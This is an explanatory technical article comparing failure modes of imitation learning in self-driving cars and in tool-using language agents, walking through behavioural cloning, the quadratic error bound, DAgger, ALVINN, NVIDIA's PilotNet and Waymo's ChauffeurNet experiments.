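# Imitation-learning failures in driving and in language agents

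## Imitation learning in cars and in language agents

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task using recorded demonstrations from an *expert*, which may be a human driver, a scripted driver in a simulator or a stronger model. The machine learns a *policy*, a rule that maps its observations, including any history it can access, to its next action. The *student* is the policy trained on the demonstrations. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one drive or task.

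Self-driving cars were an early application of imitation learning and remain a common one. More recently, developers have used much the same method to train *language agents*, which are language models that act over many turns by calling tools, such as a file search or a shell command, and reading the results. Driving researchers have documented failures in policies learned by imitation since the late 1980s, so it is natural to ask whether language agents fail in the same ways.

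### Behavioural cloning

The plainest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which treats acting as a prediction problem. The developer collects the states that the expert visited, notes what the expert did in each, and adjusts the student until its predictions match. In the formulation that Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) use in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, training looks for the student that makes this average penalty as small as possible:

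$$L(\theta) = \sum_{s} d_{\pi_e}(s) \sum_{a} \pi_e(a \mid s)\;\ell\big(a,\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is an action, $\pi_e$ is the expert, $\pi_\theta$ is the student with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is a penalty for mismatch. Integrals replace the sums when states or actions are continuous, as in driving. For a car, the penalty can be the absolute difference between the predicted and the demonstrated controls. For a language model it is usually the negative log-probability that the student assigns to each token (word fragment) of the expert's turn, summed over the turn. Language-model developers call the procedure supervised fine-tuning on trajectories.

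The important symbol is $d_{\pi_e}$, the distribution of states that the expert's behaviour produces. The student's loss is an average over only those states. Suppose that two cloned policies steer identically in the centre of a lane, but near the verge one steers back and the other keeps going straight. If the expert never went near the verge, the two policies have the same training loss and the same loss on held-out recordings of that expert, even though only the first would recover after drifting towards the verge.

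This gap does not arise in ordinary supervised learning, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trace the difference to feedback: the action at one step affects the input at the next. Performance in use therefore depends on the student's average error over the states that the student itself reaches, which training did not measure. Low training loss can still be enough if the student can represent the expert's policy exactly and the data cover the task, because more data will then drive the error towards zero. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did very well on several popular research benchmarks for this reason, and they argue that those benchmarks are too easy to stand in for real driving.

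### A car and a software agent side by side

The same objective applies to very different systems. The driving example here is the set-up that Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The language-agent example comes from the experiments of Li and colleagues, whose student models repair bugs in real software projects.

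| | Car in the simulator | Agent repairing software |
|---|---|---|
| State available to the policy | One camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "take the next right" | The bug report plus every earlier action and tool output |
| Action | Low-level vehicle controls | One turn of text, which may hold reasoning and a tool call |
| History | None, apart from what the speed reveals | The whole transcript |
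| Expert | A scripted driver with privileged information about the scene | A larger language model that reads the same transcript |
| End of episode | Arrival, a time limit or a collision above a set force | A "finish" action or a limit on turns |
| Success | Arrival in time without such a collision | A final patch that passes the project's tests |

Other self-driving cars use longer histories, and many learn from human drivers. The row on history still marks a real difference, because a language agent can hardly work without a record of which files it has opened and what it has changed. Its state therefore includes its earlier text and any mistakes in it.

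*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a student model that spent the first 29 turns of a repair task looking for the bug without finding it. By turn 30, the code could differ from the code in an expert's demonstration, and the model's input also contained 29 turns of unsuccessful search in the student's own words. When a car drifts off course, a single camera frame contains no such record of its earlier actions, although its position and speed reflect them.

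Treating the whole transcript as the agent's state is a simplification for long tasks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026), a technical report on a family of agent models, defines the state as the current contents of the context window and the action as one completion by the model. The program around the model may truncate or rewrite the window between turns, and MiniMax counts this program, along with the tools, as part of the environment.

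### The vocabulary of failure

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the student reaches when it acts on its own. A car half a metre too close to the verge has a camera view that careful drivers seldom record. Similarly, an agent with 29 turns of failed search in its transcript is in a state that is rare in its training data if the demonstrations came from an expert that found bugs quickly.

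*Compounding error* is the growth of total error over a trajectory because one mistake leads to states in which further mistakes are more likely. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small deviation from the lane centre that accumulates until the car leaves the drivable area. In a hypothetical example with a language agent, the agent edits the wrong file, breaks a test and spends its remaining turns on that failure. Covariate shift does not have to lead to compounding error, because a student that copes with unfamiliar states can recover from a mistake.

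The classic remedy for both is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The student acts, the expert supplies the actions it would have taken in the states the student reached, and the student is retrained on those actions. Data from states the student reached are called *on-policy data*.

*Causal confusion* means learning to act on something that accompanies the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light can predict braking almost perfectly from it, and so achieves a low training loss. On the road, it doesn't start braking because the light is off until the brake is applied. An identical network with the dashboard masked out has to rely on the pedestrian ahead, and drives well. A language agent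 could make a similar mistake if it learned from an expert that always ran the tests just before submitting a patch. The agent might submit after any test run, whether or not the tests had passed.

The misleading cue is often the policy's own previous action. In this *copycat problem*, the policy repeats or extrapolates its last action, which it can read from its history. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car at a yellow light. In the demonstrations, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. A student policy that learns this pattern and brakes by mistake then keeps braking. A language agent's transcript includes its last command, so the agent could in principle make the same error, for example by repeating a search that found nothing.

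A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training or test data but fails when conditions change. A car might recognise a junction by the building on its corner and then miss the turn in another town. In agent data the cue can be the answer itself. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) filtered out agent trajectories in which the solution had leaked through the project's saved history of changes or an internet lookup. A student trained on such cases could learn to look up fixes, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

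These categories overlap, and researchers disagree about how much. De Haan and colleagues treat causal confusion as a distinct failure that becomes visible under covariate shift. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments could observe all the relevant variables, so there was no hidden cause. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited model, which leaves the learner relying on a feature that shifts badly once the learner is in control. The terms are still worth separating because they call for different experiments. Researchers can show covariate shift by comparing the states that the learner and expert reach, but to show causal confusion they have to change or hide the suspected cue and see whether the behaviour changes.

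The *long tail* consists of the many kinds of situation that are each too rare to be well represented in the data. Codevilla and colleagues describe real driving as a few simple behaviours plus a heavy tail of complex reactions to rare events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry. A software agent's tail includes projects with unusual languages or build tools. Some of these are also hard to collect on purpose. MiniMax found that building runnable copies of projects was less reliable for languages other than Python, because dependencies varied and versions conflicted.

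Finally, there are two ways to score a policy. *Open-loop evaluation* scores its predictions on recorded states, so its actions never change what it sees next. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy's actions determine what it sees next. (For agents, the usual terms are offline and online.) The two methods can rank policies differently. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video-game city, comparing a network that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The network with history predicted held-out demonstrations better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, however, it needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The reported spread around these driving figures is wide, although the network without history also did better on distance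 travelled.

Singhal and colleagues had a loosely similar problem with agents. Before fine-tuning, they scored models on how well they predicted the decisive turns of recorded agent trajectories. The scores improved with extra training but did not correlate closely enough with later success on live tasks to guide decisions. The models went through another stage of training between the two measurements, so open-loop scoring may not be the only cause of the mismatch.

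### How developers train agents in 2026

Behavioural cloning is now only part of training a language agent. MiniMax's report on its M2 model describes the usual order. The company first pretrained the model on 29.2 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic writing, code and other text. It then fine-tuned the model on trajectories that interleave reasoning, tool calls and results. To obtain them, it sampled many attempts, with strong teacher models supplying trajectories in several task areas, and kept those that passed checks. The company intended this stage to provide a good starting point for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The rewards covered task performance, speed and the form of intermediate steps.

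Other developers vary these training stages. Singhal and colleagues, at NVIDIA, report that frontier models now include a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their own midtraining used up to 500 billion tokens, most of them natural software data such as whole code repositories and proposed changes. Agent trajectories made up 10%, so imitation began before fine-tuning. Developers can also use imitation at the end of training. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation in place of the final mixed round of reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, the student produces the text and a teacher model supplies the target probabilities for it. The student still imitates the teacher, but on states the student reached, which removes the cause of covariate shift in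 cloning.

Small models are trained in a similar way. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning, the last of them for agent tasks. Its fine-tuning also differs from standard cloning in that incorrect turns stay in the transcript as context, but the model does not train on them. This is meant to teach it to recover from mistakes. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, instead teaches recovery during reinforcement learning.

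Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, call reinforcement learning a dominant paradigm for improving language agents, and few current frontier agents learn by imitation alone. Yang and colleagues survey a large literature on driving that also starts with a policy trained by imitation, then refines it with teachers, preferences or rewards. The comparison between cars and agents therefore concerns the imitation stage of each. Later training may or may not repair the failures that cloning produces in that stage.

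The imitation stage still affects how well the final agent performs. In *Orchard*'s experiments on agents that operate graphical interfaces, reinforcement learning consistently reached higher success rates when it started from the fine-tuned model than from the base model.

### When a failure carries over

A driving failure counts as carrying over to language agents only if someone has measured it in agents and the same mechanism explains it there.

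The second condition is harder to meet. Lauffer and colleagues observed that open-source models often fall into loops, most commonly by reading one or more files in chunks over many turns. These loops were harmful enough as training data that the researchers discarded any trajectory with the same action three times in a row or 20 or more consecutive file-reading commands. An agent that keeps issuing the same command resembles a car that keeps braking because it was braking a moment ago, and it may be the same failure. But language models might also repeat themselves for reasons unrelated to copied demonstrations, or the agent may have run out of useful things to try. Counting loops doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, an experimenter would have to alter the previous action in the transcript, leave the rest of the information intact, and check whether the next action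 followed the alteration.

Covariate shift is easier to test, since it is a claim about which states the student reaches and how it behaves there. Li and colleagues let their students act, then measured how far each student's choices diverged from the teacher's on the resulting transcripts. This is the right kind of measurement, but they made it on a student with 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the 230 billion of MiniMax's M2. A positive result shows that covariate shift occurs in language agents, but separate evidence is needed to show how large its effect is in bigger models after reinforcement learning.

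## ALVINN, DAgger and how small steering errors grow

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van, the Navlab, at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes the first version, which was trained on simulated road images and drove at walking pace along a 400-metre path through the campus woods. The 1,200 images took about six hours of computing to generate and had to resemble the real road closely. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on roads with gentler bends than the test road went wrong at a sharp curve.

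Pomerleau therefore replaced the artificial scenes with camera images taken while a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour. The network learned to predict the person's steering from the current image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels. This was behavioural cloning on real roads. Pomerleau saw that, because the person kept to the centre of the road, the training data would have no examples of getting back from the edge, where the network would sometimes stray when it drove by itself.

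### Recoveries that the driver never showed

Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. For every camera image, it generated 14 more, showing the road as it would have looked from seven positions to the left and seven to the right, at intervals of 0.25 metres. The software shifted nearby parts of the road further across the image than distant ones to keep the perspective correct.

Each new image also needed a new steering label, because the driver's action was right only for the van's real position. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes how this worked in a version that used random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and rotations of up to 6 degrees. The software assumed that the driver was steering towards a point a fixed distance ahead, and calculated the steering that would bring the displaced van to the same point. If the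 van seemed to be a metre too far left in an image, the software therefore labelled that image with an instruction to steer right.

The shifted images also added variety to the training data. Without them, the network would have seen hundreds of nearly identical scenes on a long straight road and forgotten how to handle curves. Pomerleau also kept a store of 200 recent examples, replacing 15 at a time by rules meant to keep the store varied. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving, the network could steer at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. Separate networks drove for up to half a mile on a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

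Pomerleau did not report a drive without the shifted images, so ALVINN's success does not show how soon a network trained without them would have left the road. The images also did not fill other gaps in the training data, and ALVINN had early forms of the shortcut and long-tail problems. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch, and the van swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a later paper on the system, adds that a four-minute training run contained few if any passing cars, and that meeting one could cause erratic driving.

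### NVIDIA's side cameras

A quarter of a century later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA built a much larger network on the same plan, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen of the car that collected their data. The left and right cameras recorded what the centre camera would have seen if the car had been off to one side. The network used only the centre camera when it drove.

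The side cameras supplied real images from two shifted positions. For positions in between, and for all rotations, software transformed the image from the nearest camera, treating everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles and trees but did little harm to training. The label for each transformed image was the steering that would return the car to the desired position and direction within two seconds. The team drew the artificial shifts and rotations from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation it had measured in human drivers, so the training data included larger deviations than people normally make.

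Before they had a suitable car, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues trained a network on car data and tried it in a small wheeled robot on a cycle path, as they recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020). The training images included sideways shifts but no rotations. The robot followed the path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that it could recover from being off-centre but not from pointing in the wrong direction. They added rotated images with corrected steering, and the robot then stayed on the path. This was an informal test on one robot, but it suggests that a policy can recover from one kind of error and still fail to recover from another.

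The 2016 system controlled only the steering and learned from about 72 hours of driving. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also covered 10 miles of a divided highway without a takeover. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes. By mid-2020, after many other improvements, the best version averaged about 500 km on highways between takeovers.

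The system was still sensitive to its surroundings. For a demonstration in Las Vegas, the team trained it on a closed course in rainy weather. Its driving got worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lane after the organisers changed the fences and banners around the course. New training data from the site fixed both problems.

Shifted images work because a designer can calculate both the displaced view and the right correction from the geometry of the road. Later systems, including Waymo's ChauffeurNet, perturbed recorded driving for the same purpose. Language agents have no comparable formula. A developer who inserts a wrong edit into a transcript of a successful bug repair has to run the edit to see what the tools return, and still needs an expert to supply the next command.

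### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Artificial perturbations protect only against the errors a designer includes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage that the remaining errors can do, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task consists of $T$ decisions, and that each step costs between 0 and 1, with 1 for a step that goes completely wrong. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's error rate, meaning how often it disagrees with the expert, averaged over states that the *expert* visits. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts, and $\pi^*$ for the expert. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the result is

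$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

To see why, imagine that the expert drives with the student in the passenger seat, and that someone marks each step at which the student would have acted differently. Up to the first mark, the student would have produced exactly the same drive, given the same traffic and the same luck. The chance that the student has left the expert's path by step $t$ is therefore no greater than the sum of the disagreement rates up to that step. Call the rate at step $i$ $\epsilon_i$, so that all $T$ of them add up to $T\epsilon$. After leaving the path, the student can incur an extra cost of at most 1 per step. Adding up the steps gives

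$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} T\epsilon \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because a longer task has more chances for a first error, and the other because that error can spoil every remaining step.

Take a student with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a task of 50 steps. If each error spoils only its own step, the student loses $50 \times 0.001 = 0.05$ steps on average. Now suppose that the first error spoils its own step and all the later ones. The chance that the student has erred by step $t$ is $1 - 0.999^t$, so the average loss is

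$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1 - 0.999^{t}\right) \approx 1.25$$

or about 1.3 steps, which is 25 times as many. Most drives are still perfect, since about 95 in 100 contain no error at all. The other five lose about half their steps each. The table shows how the gap widens with the length of the task.

| Steps in the task | Average loss if errors stay isolated | Average loss if the first error spoils the rest | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
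|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the task from 50 to 100 steps nearly quadruples the loss in the third column. The growth slows in long tasks because a student can't lose more steps than the task has. At 1,000 steps, the bound is no longer informative.

The bound describes a worst case, but some tasks do behave this badly. The course notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) describe a game in which a player sees a 0 or a 1 at each step and presses one of two buttons. After the first step, the correct button depends on both the picture and the previous button. An expert can follow this simple rule perfectly. A student that presses one wrong button and then follows the rule will keep pressing the wrong button until it makes another mistake. Ross and colleagues cite a formula for a closely related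 prediction task. With the numbers above, it gives an average of about 1.23 wrong answers in 50, close to the 1.25 just calculated.

Driving is usually more forgiving. A car 20 centimetres from the lane centre can still drive the rest of its route well, and a slightly wrong steering angle may be easy to correct. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends treating $T$ as an effective horizon, which depends on how long one mistake keeps causing trouble, rather than as the number of decisions in the task. If each error affects about 10 steps and the student then recovers, the expected loss in the 50-step example is about 0.5 and grows in proportion to the length of the drive. Later theory revises the bound further.

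The derivation isn't specific to cars, so it also applies to a language agent if each turn counts as one decision. Li and colleagues cite the quadratic worst case as a reason to change how developers train such agents. That worst case is an upper bound, though, and doesn't show that an agent's errors grow that fast.

### How DAgger works

Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the student influence which states the expert labels. One version trains a separate policy for each time step, using states reached by the policies for earlier steps. This stops errors from compounding but is impractical for a long drive. Another version, called SMILe, gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of trained policies of varying quality.

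DAgger keeps a single policy and lets the dataset grow instead. Ross and colleagues set out the algorithm as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first student on the recorded states and actions.
2. In each later round $i$, a mixture of expert and student acts, written $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$. At each step the expert has control with probability $\beta_i$, and the student $\hat{\pi}_i$ has control otherwise.
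3. For every state that the mixture reaches, the expert supplies the action it would take there, even if the student was in control.
4. The developer adds these pairs of states and expert actions to all the earlier data and trains a new student on the whole set.
5. After $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the student that does best in validation.

Sharing control between the expert and the student is optional, but it keeps the data useful in early rounds, when the student may make so many mistakes that it spends its time in states a better student would never reach. The expert's share, $\beta_i$, shrinks over the rounds. In the simplest version, the expert has full control in the first round and none afterwards. Keeping the old data also matters, because a student trained only on its latest mistakes could lose the ability to drive normally.

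DAgger's guarantee uses a different error rate from the quadratic bound. If $\epsilon$ is the rate of disagreement on states that the *student* visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof imagines a drive that the student begins and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by no more than $u$. After $T$ such moves the student is driving alone, and the changes add up to at most $uT\epsilon$.

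This bound is linear in $T$ only if $u$ stays small as the task gets longer, which requires that the expert can recover from the student's mistakes. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 50$, it allows a loss of 0.05 steps when $u = 1$. If even the expert can't recover, on-policy data contains no recovery for the student to learn. One mistake can then ruin all 50 steps, so $u = 50$ and the bound returns to 2.5.

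The theorem also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$ and the expert's share of control to shrink towards zero. In its simplest form, it assumes that each round supplies unlimited data. The training method must also be *no-regret*, meaning that over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this by assuming a strongly convex loss, which generally doesn't hold for deep neural networks. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for simpler learners, such as linear predictors, though he considers DAgger remarkably effective beyond them.

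Finally, the guarantee applies to at least one of the students trained along the way, not necessarily the last. If no policy the student can represent matches the expert on all the collected states, the error rate stays high and the linear bound doesn't help much.

### Tests in two video games

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. When a kart fell off, the game put it back in the centre of the track. A human expert steered with a joystick while the kart moved at a fixed speed. The student updated the steering five times a second, using a linear function of the colours in a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

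Plain cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were so similar that extra ones contained little about recovery. According to Bagnell, plain cloning averaged 3 to 4 failures per lap. SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

The failure of cloning is good evidence for covariate shift, because two simpler explanations don't fit. A linear student could handle the track, since DAgger trained one to drive it without falling. The cloned student had not memorised its training data, because according to Bagnell its errors on held-out examples were close to its training errors. The remaining difference between cloning and DAgger was which states had expert labels. However, this evidence comes from one track, at one speed, with no other traffic.

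The researchers' other game was *Super Mario Bros.*, in which a character runs through a stage of gaps and enemies. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario pressed up against one. The cloned student regularly got stuck against obstacles and did not jump, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger collected labels for those stuck states, so its student learned to escape them. That student travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, where a full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300. Letting the planner keep some control in the early rounds raised the average slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030, perhaps because it freed Mario and produced more varied data.

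DAgger's gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition. The student read words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter as part of the input for the next. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stayed the same. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much a policy's output changes its next input. That effect is large in driving. In a language agent it probably depends on the action, since a search leaves the project unchanged, but an edit can break it.

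### Labelling states while the car drives itself

DAgger is awkward to use with a human expert in a real car. Bagnell describes the system as recording the teacher's steering corrections without executing them. People normally steer by watching how the car responds and adjusting, so their labels may be worse without that response. The most useful states for training are also the most dangerous. When a student steers towards oncoming traffic, the safety driver has to take over, which ends the student's run. In the racing game, a kart that fell off was simply returned to the centre of the track.

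Human experts can still work despite these difficulties. Bagnell reports that DAgger trained a flying robot to dodge trees nearly as well as the human pilot it learned from. But a program is a more convenient expert. Language agents have an advantage here because another model can read any transcript and write the next turn. Li and colleagues had their teacher model do this at every turn.

In *Learning by cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues built such an expert for cars in the CARLA simulator. A handwritten autopilot, which used the simulator's internal state, first drove 100 routes, about four hours in total. The researchers then trained a "privileged" agent to copy it. This agent received an exact overhead map of nearby lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians instead of a camera image. Randomly shifting the map by up to a metre and rotating it by up to 5 degrees taught the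 agent to return to its lane, much as ALVINN's altered images had done, but a map was easy to shift and rotate without visual distortion.

The privileged agent then taught a student that had only a forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command. The student first learned from the recorded routes, then drove in the simulator while the privileged agent labelled every state the student reached. Because the driving was simulated, nobody had to sit in the car and crashes did no harm. The privileged agent could also label each state for several commands at once, giving the paths for turning left, turning right and driving straight on from the same spot. Training with DAgger alone, without the recorded routes, reached the same final accuracy but took longer.

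The student completed every task in the original CARLA benchmark, which no earlier system had done. That benchmark does not count collisions or red-light violations as failures, so Chen and colleagues analysed them separately. In most conditions, the student committed at most a tenth as many infractions as CILRS, the best earlier system. On the stricter NoCrash benchmark, in which a serious collision ends the attempt, its success rate in dense traffic was 18 percentage points above the previous best. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of on-policy labels, because the new system also had a different kind of teacher and learned from that teacher's outputs for several commands at once.

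An expert that sees the true state of the world can also give labels that the student can't follow. If the expert's overhead map includes a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, the expert may brake for someone who doesn't appear in the student's camera image. Querying the expert in more states doesn't solve this, because the student's input still doesn't show the pedestrian.

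## ChauffeurNet and the limits of 30 million driving examples

DAgger needs an expert who can label whatever states the student reaches, which is hard to arrange with human drivers on real roads. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, instead trained a neural network on about two months of recorded expert driving, without reinforcement learning or new labels from drivers. With plain cloning, the car got stuck behind parked cars or hit them, so the researchers changed both the data and the training objective.

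### What the network received and predicted

ChauffeurNet worked from an overhead map instead of camera images. Waymo's perception software found the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the car, and the system drew them on the map as boxes. The map also showed lanes, stop signs, kerbs, traffic lights, speed limits and the planned route. It covered 80 by 80 metres, with 64 metres ahead of the car. Further layers showed where other road users had been over the past second, and a trail of dots marked the car's own positions over the past eight seconds.

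From this, the network predicted ten future positions at intervals of 0.2 seconds, with a heading and speed for each. A separate controller turned this two-second path into steering and acceleration. The network didn't have to learn to recognise a lorry or decide how hard to brake, so neither task can explain why it failed in simulation.

The paper's introduction gives the dataset size as 30 million examples and its data section gives about 26 million, but both equate it to about 60 days of continuous driving. The lower figure fits better if the examples were 0.2 seconds apart, since 26 million of them would last almost exactly 60 days. The researchers removed long stationary periods and all highway driving, for which the 64-metre forward view was too short.

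### Four changes to cloning

The trail of past positions exposed the network to the copycat problem. Bansal and colleagues warn that the network might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail already showed the car slowing down, and would then never stop when it was driving the car itself.

ChauffeurNet addressed this with *past-motion dropout*, which erased the trail in half of the training examples and left only the car's current position. The network then had to use the stop sign, or something else on the map, to predict that the car would slow down. But erasing the trail also hides the car's speed. In one example from the paper, the network was very unsure how far along the road the car would be at the next step. That may be a reason to keep the trail in the other half of the examples.

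To deal with drift, the researchers perturbed recorded trajectories. They moved a trajectory's midpoint by up to 0.5 metres along each axis and changed the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the original start, the new midpoint and the original end. In the altered example, the car is off-centre and the correct path leads back to the lane. ALVINN's shifted images had the same purpose.

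The researchers discarded curves too sharp to drive but kept those that hit another vehicle or left the road. They gave perturbed examples a tenth the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

They also added losses that penalised bad outcomes directly. An imitation loss may treat an error of half a metre towards a parked car much like the same error away from it, although only one of them causes a crash. The collision loss distinguishes them:

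$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} B_k(x,y)\cdot \text{Obj}_k(x,y)$$

Here $B_k(x,y)$ is the network's estimate of the probability that its own car will cover map pixel $(x,y)$ at future step $k$. $\text{Obj}_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user occupied that pixel in the recording and 0 otherwise, and $W$ and $H$ are the map's width and height in pixels. The loss is large when the network assigns high probability to pixels that other road users occupied. A similar loss penalised leaving the road, and another penalised straying from the target path, regardless of speed. The network was also trained to predict the drivable area and the movements of other road users, which the researchers expected to improve the features it used for driving.

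The collision loss depended on the perturbed data. The expert recordings contained no collisions, so once the network's predictions were close to the expert's driving, the loss had little overlap left to penalise. Perturbed trajectories that ran into other vehicles kept the loss useful throughout training.

On those examples, however, the imitation losses pushed the network to copy a path that hit a parked car, while the collision loss pushed it away from that path. *Imitation dropout* switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, so the network learned only from the added losses on that half.

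### The comparison from M0 to M4

Bansal and colleagues trained five models, adding the changes in order. All five handled simple situations well, including stop signs, red lights, and straight and curved lanes. The researchers then ran harder tests in a closed-loop simulator, each with 20 scenarios. One test placed a parked car at the side of a two-way street, using four locations and five starting speeds. Another started the car off-centre and pointing the wrong way as it approached a bend.

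| Model | Training | Parked car | Recovery before a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Cloning with past-motion dropout | Hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck | Never recovered |
| M1 | M0 plus perturbed trajectories | Hit it about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds but did worse than M3 and M4 at higher ones |
| M2 | M1 plus the added losses | Hit it about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds but did worse than M3 and M4 at higher ones |
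| M3 | M2 with the imitation losses at half weight | Hit it about half the time | Always recovered |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Hit it in 10% of scenarios | Always recovered |

The recovery test gives the clearest evidence of covariate shift. M0, trained on about 60 days of expert driving, never recovered in the test. M1 differed only in adding perturbed trajectories to the training data, and this was enough for the car to recover at lower speeds.

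Collisions with parked cars were harder to prevent. Neither the perturbed trajectories nor the added losses brought the collision rate much below half while imitation kept its full weight, and halving that weight didn't help much. M4, which used imitation dropout, did far better, even though dropout also halves the weight of the imitation losses on average. The researchers conclude that dropout works better than reweighting, but their results don't explain why. M4 still collided in two of the 20 scenarios (10%), and the fastest approaches may have left too little time for any driver to get round the parked car.

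M4 wasn't the best model in every test. When the car came up behind a slower vehicle, some models braked to a standstill and stayed there. At the largest speed differences, most models couldn't stop in time, and M3 did better than M4. In two scenarios, M4 steered too aggressively to pass the slow vehicle and grazed the left edge of the road. Training that helped it pass parked cars may also have made it pass moving ones too readily.

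Each scenario is worth 5 percentage points, so these tests are too small to establish precise failure rates. Because the researchers added the changes in a fixed order, the comparison can't show how well imitation dropout would work without the perturbed trajectories. Every model used past-motion dropout, so its benefit is unknown, and even M0, the "pure imitation" baseline, had some protection against copying its own past motion.

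### Removing the stop sign

A car that stops at every stop sign may be responding to something other than the sign. In recorded driving, a stop sign usually appears with a junction, perhaps a crossing, and a car that has begun to slow down. A model could predict the stop from any of these.

To check, the researchers ran M4 in 20 scenarios with stop signs drawn on the map, then again with the signs erased and everything else unchanged. M4 behaved correctly in all of them. In the example that Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) describes, the car came to a full stop with the sign but not without it. If the junction or the earlier slowing had been enough to make M4 stop, it would have stopped both times. In another 20 scenarios, the researchers removed the vehicles that the car had been stopping behind, and it drove on.

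This test is stronger evidence than a high score on recorded stops because it changes the suspected cause while keeping the accompanying cues. Causal confusion could still occur in situations the researchers didn't test. They also tested only M4 this way, so the result doesn't show which part of its training made it respond to the sign.

The experiment is easy on an overhead map because erasing a sign changes only a few pixels. It would be harder on a coding agent's transcript, because a researcher who removed a failed test result would also have to remove every other mention of the failure, including any in the agent's own earlier text.

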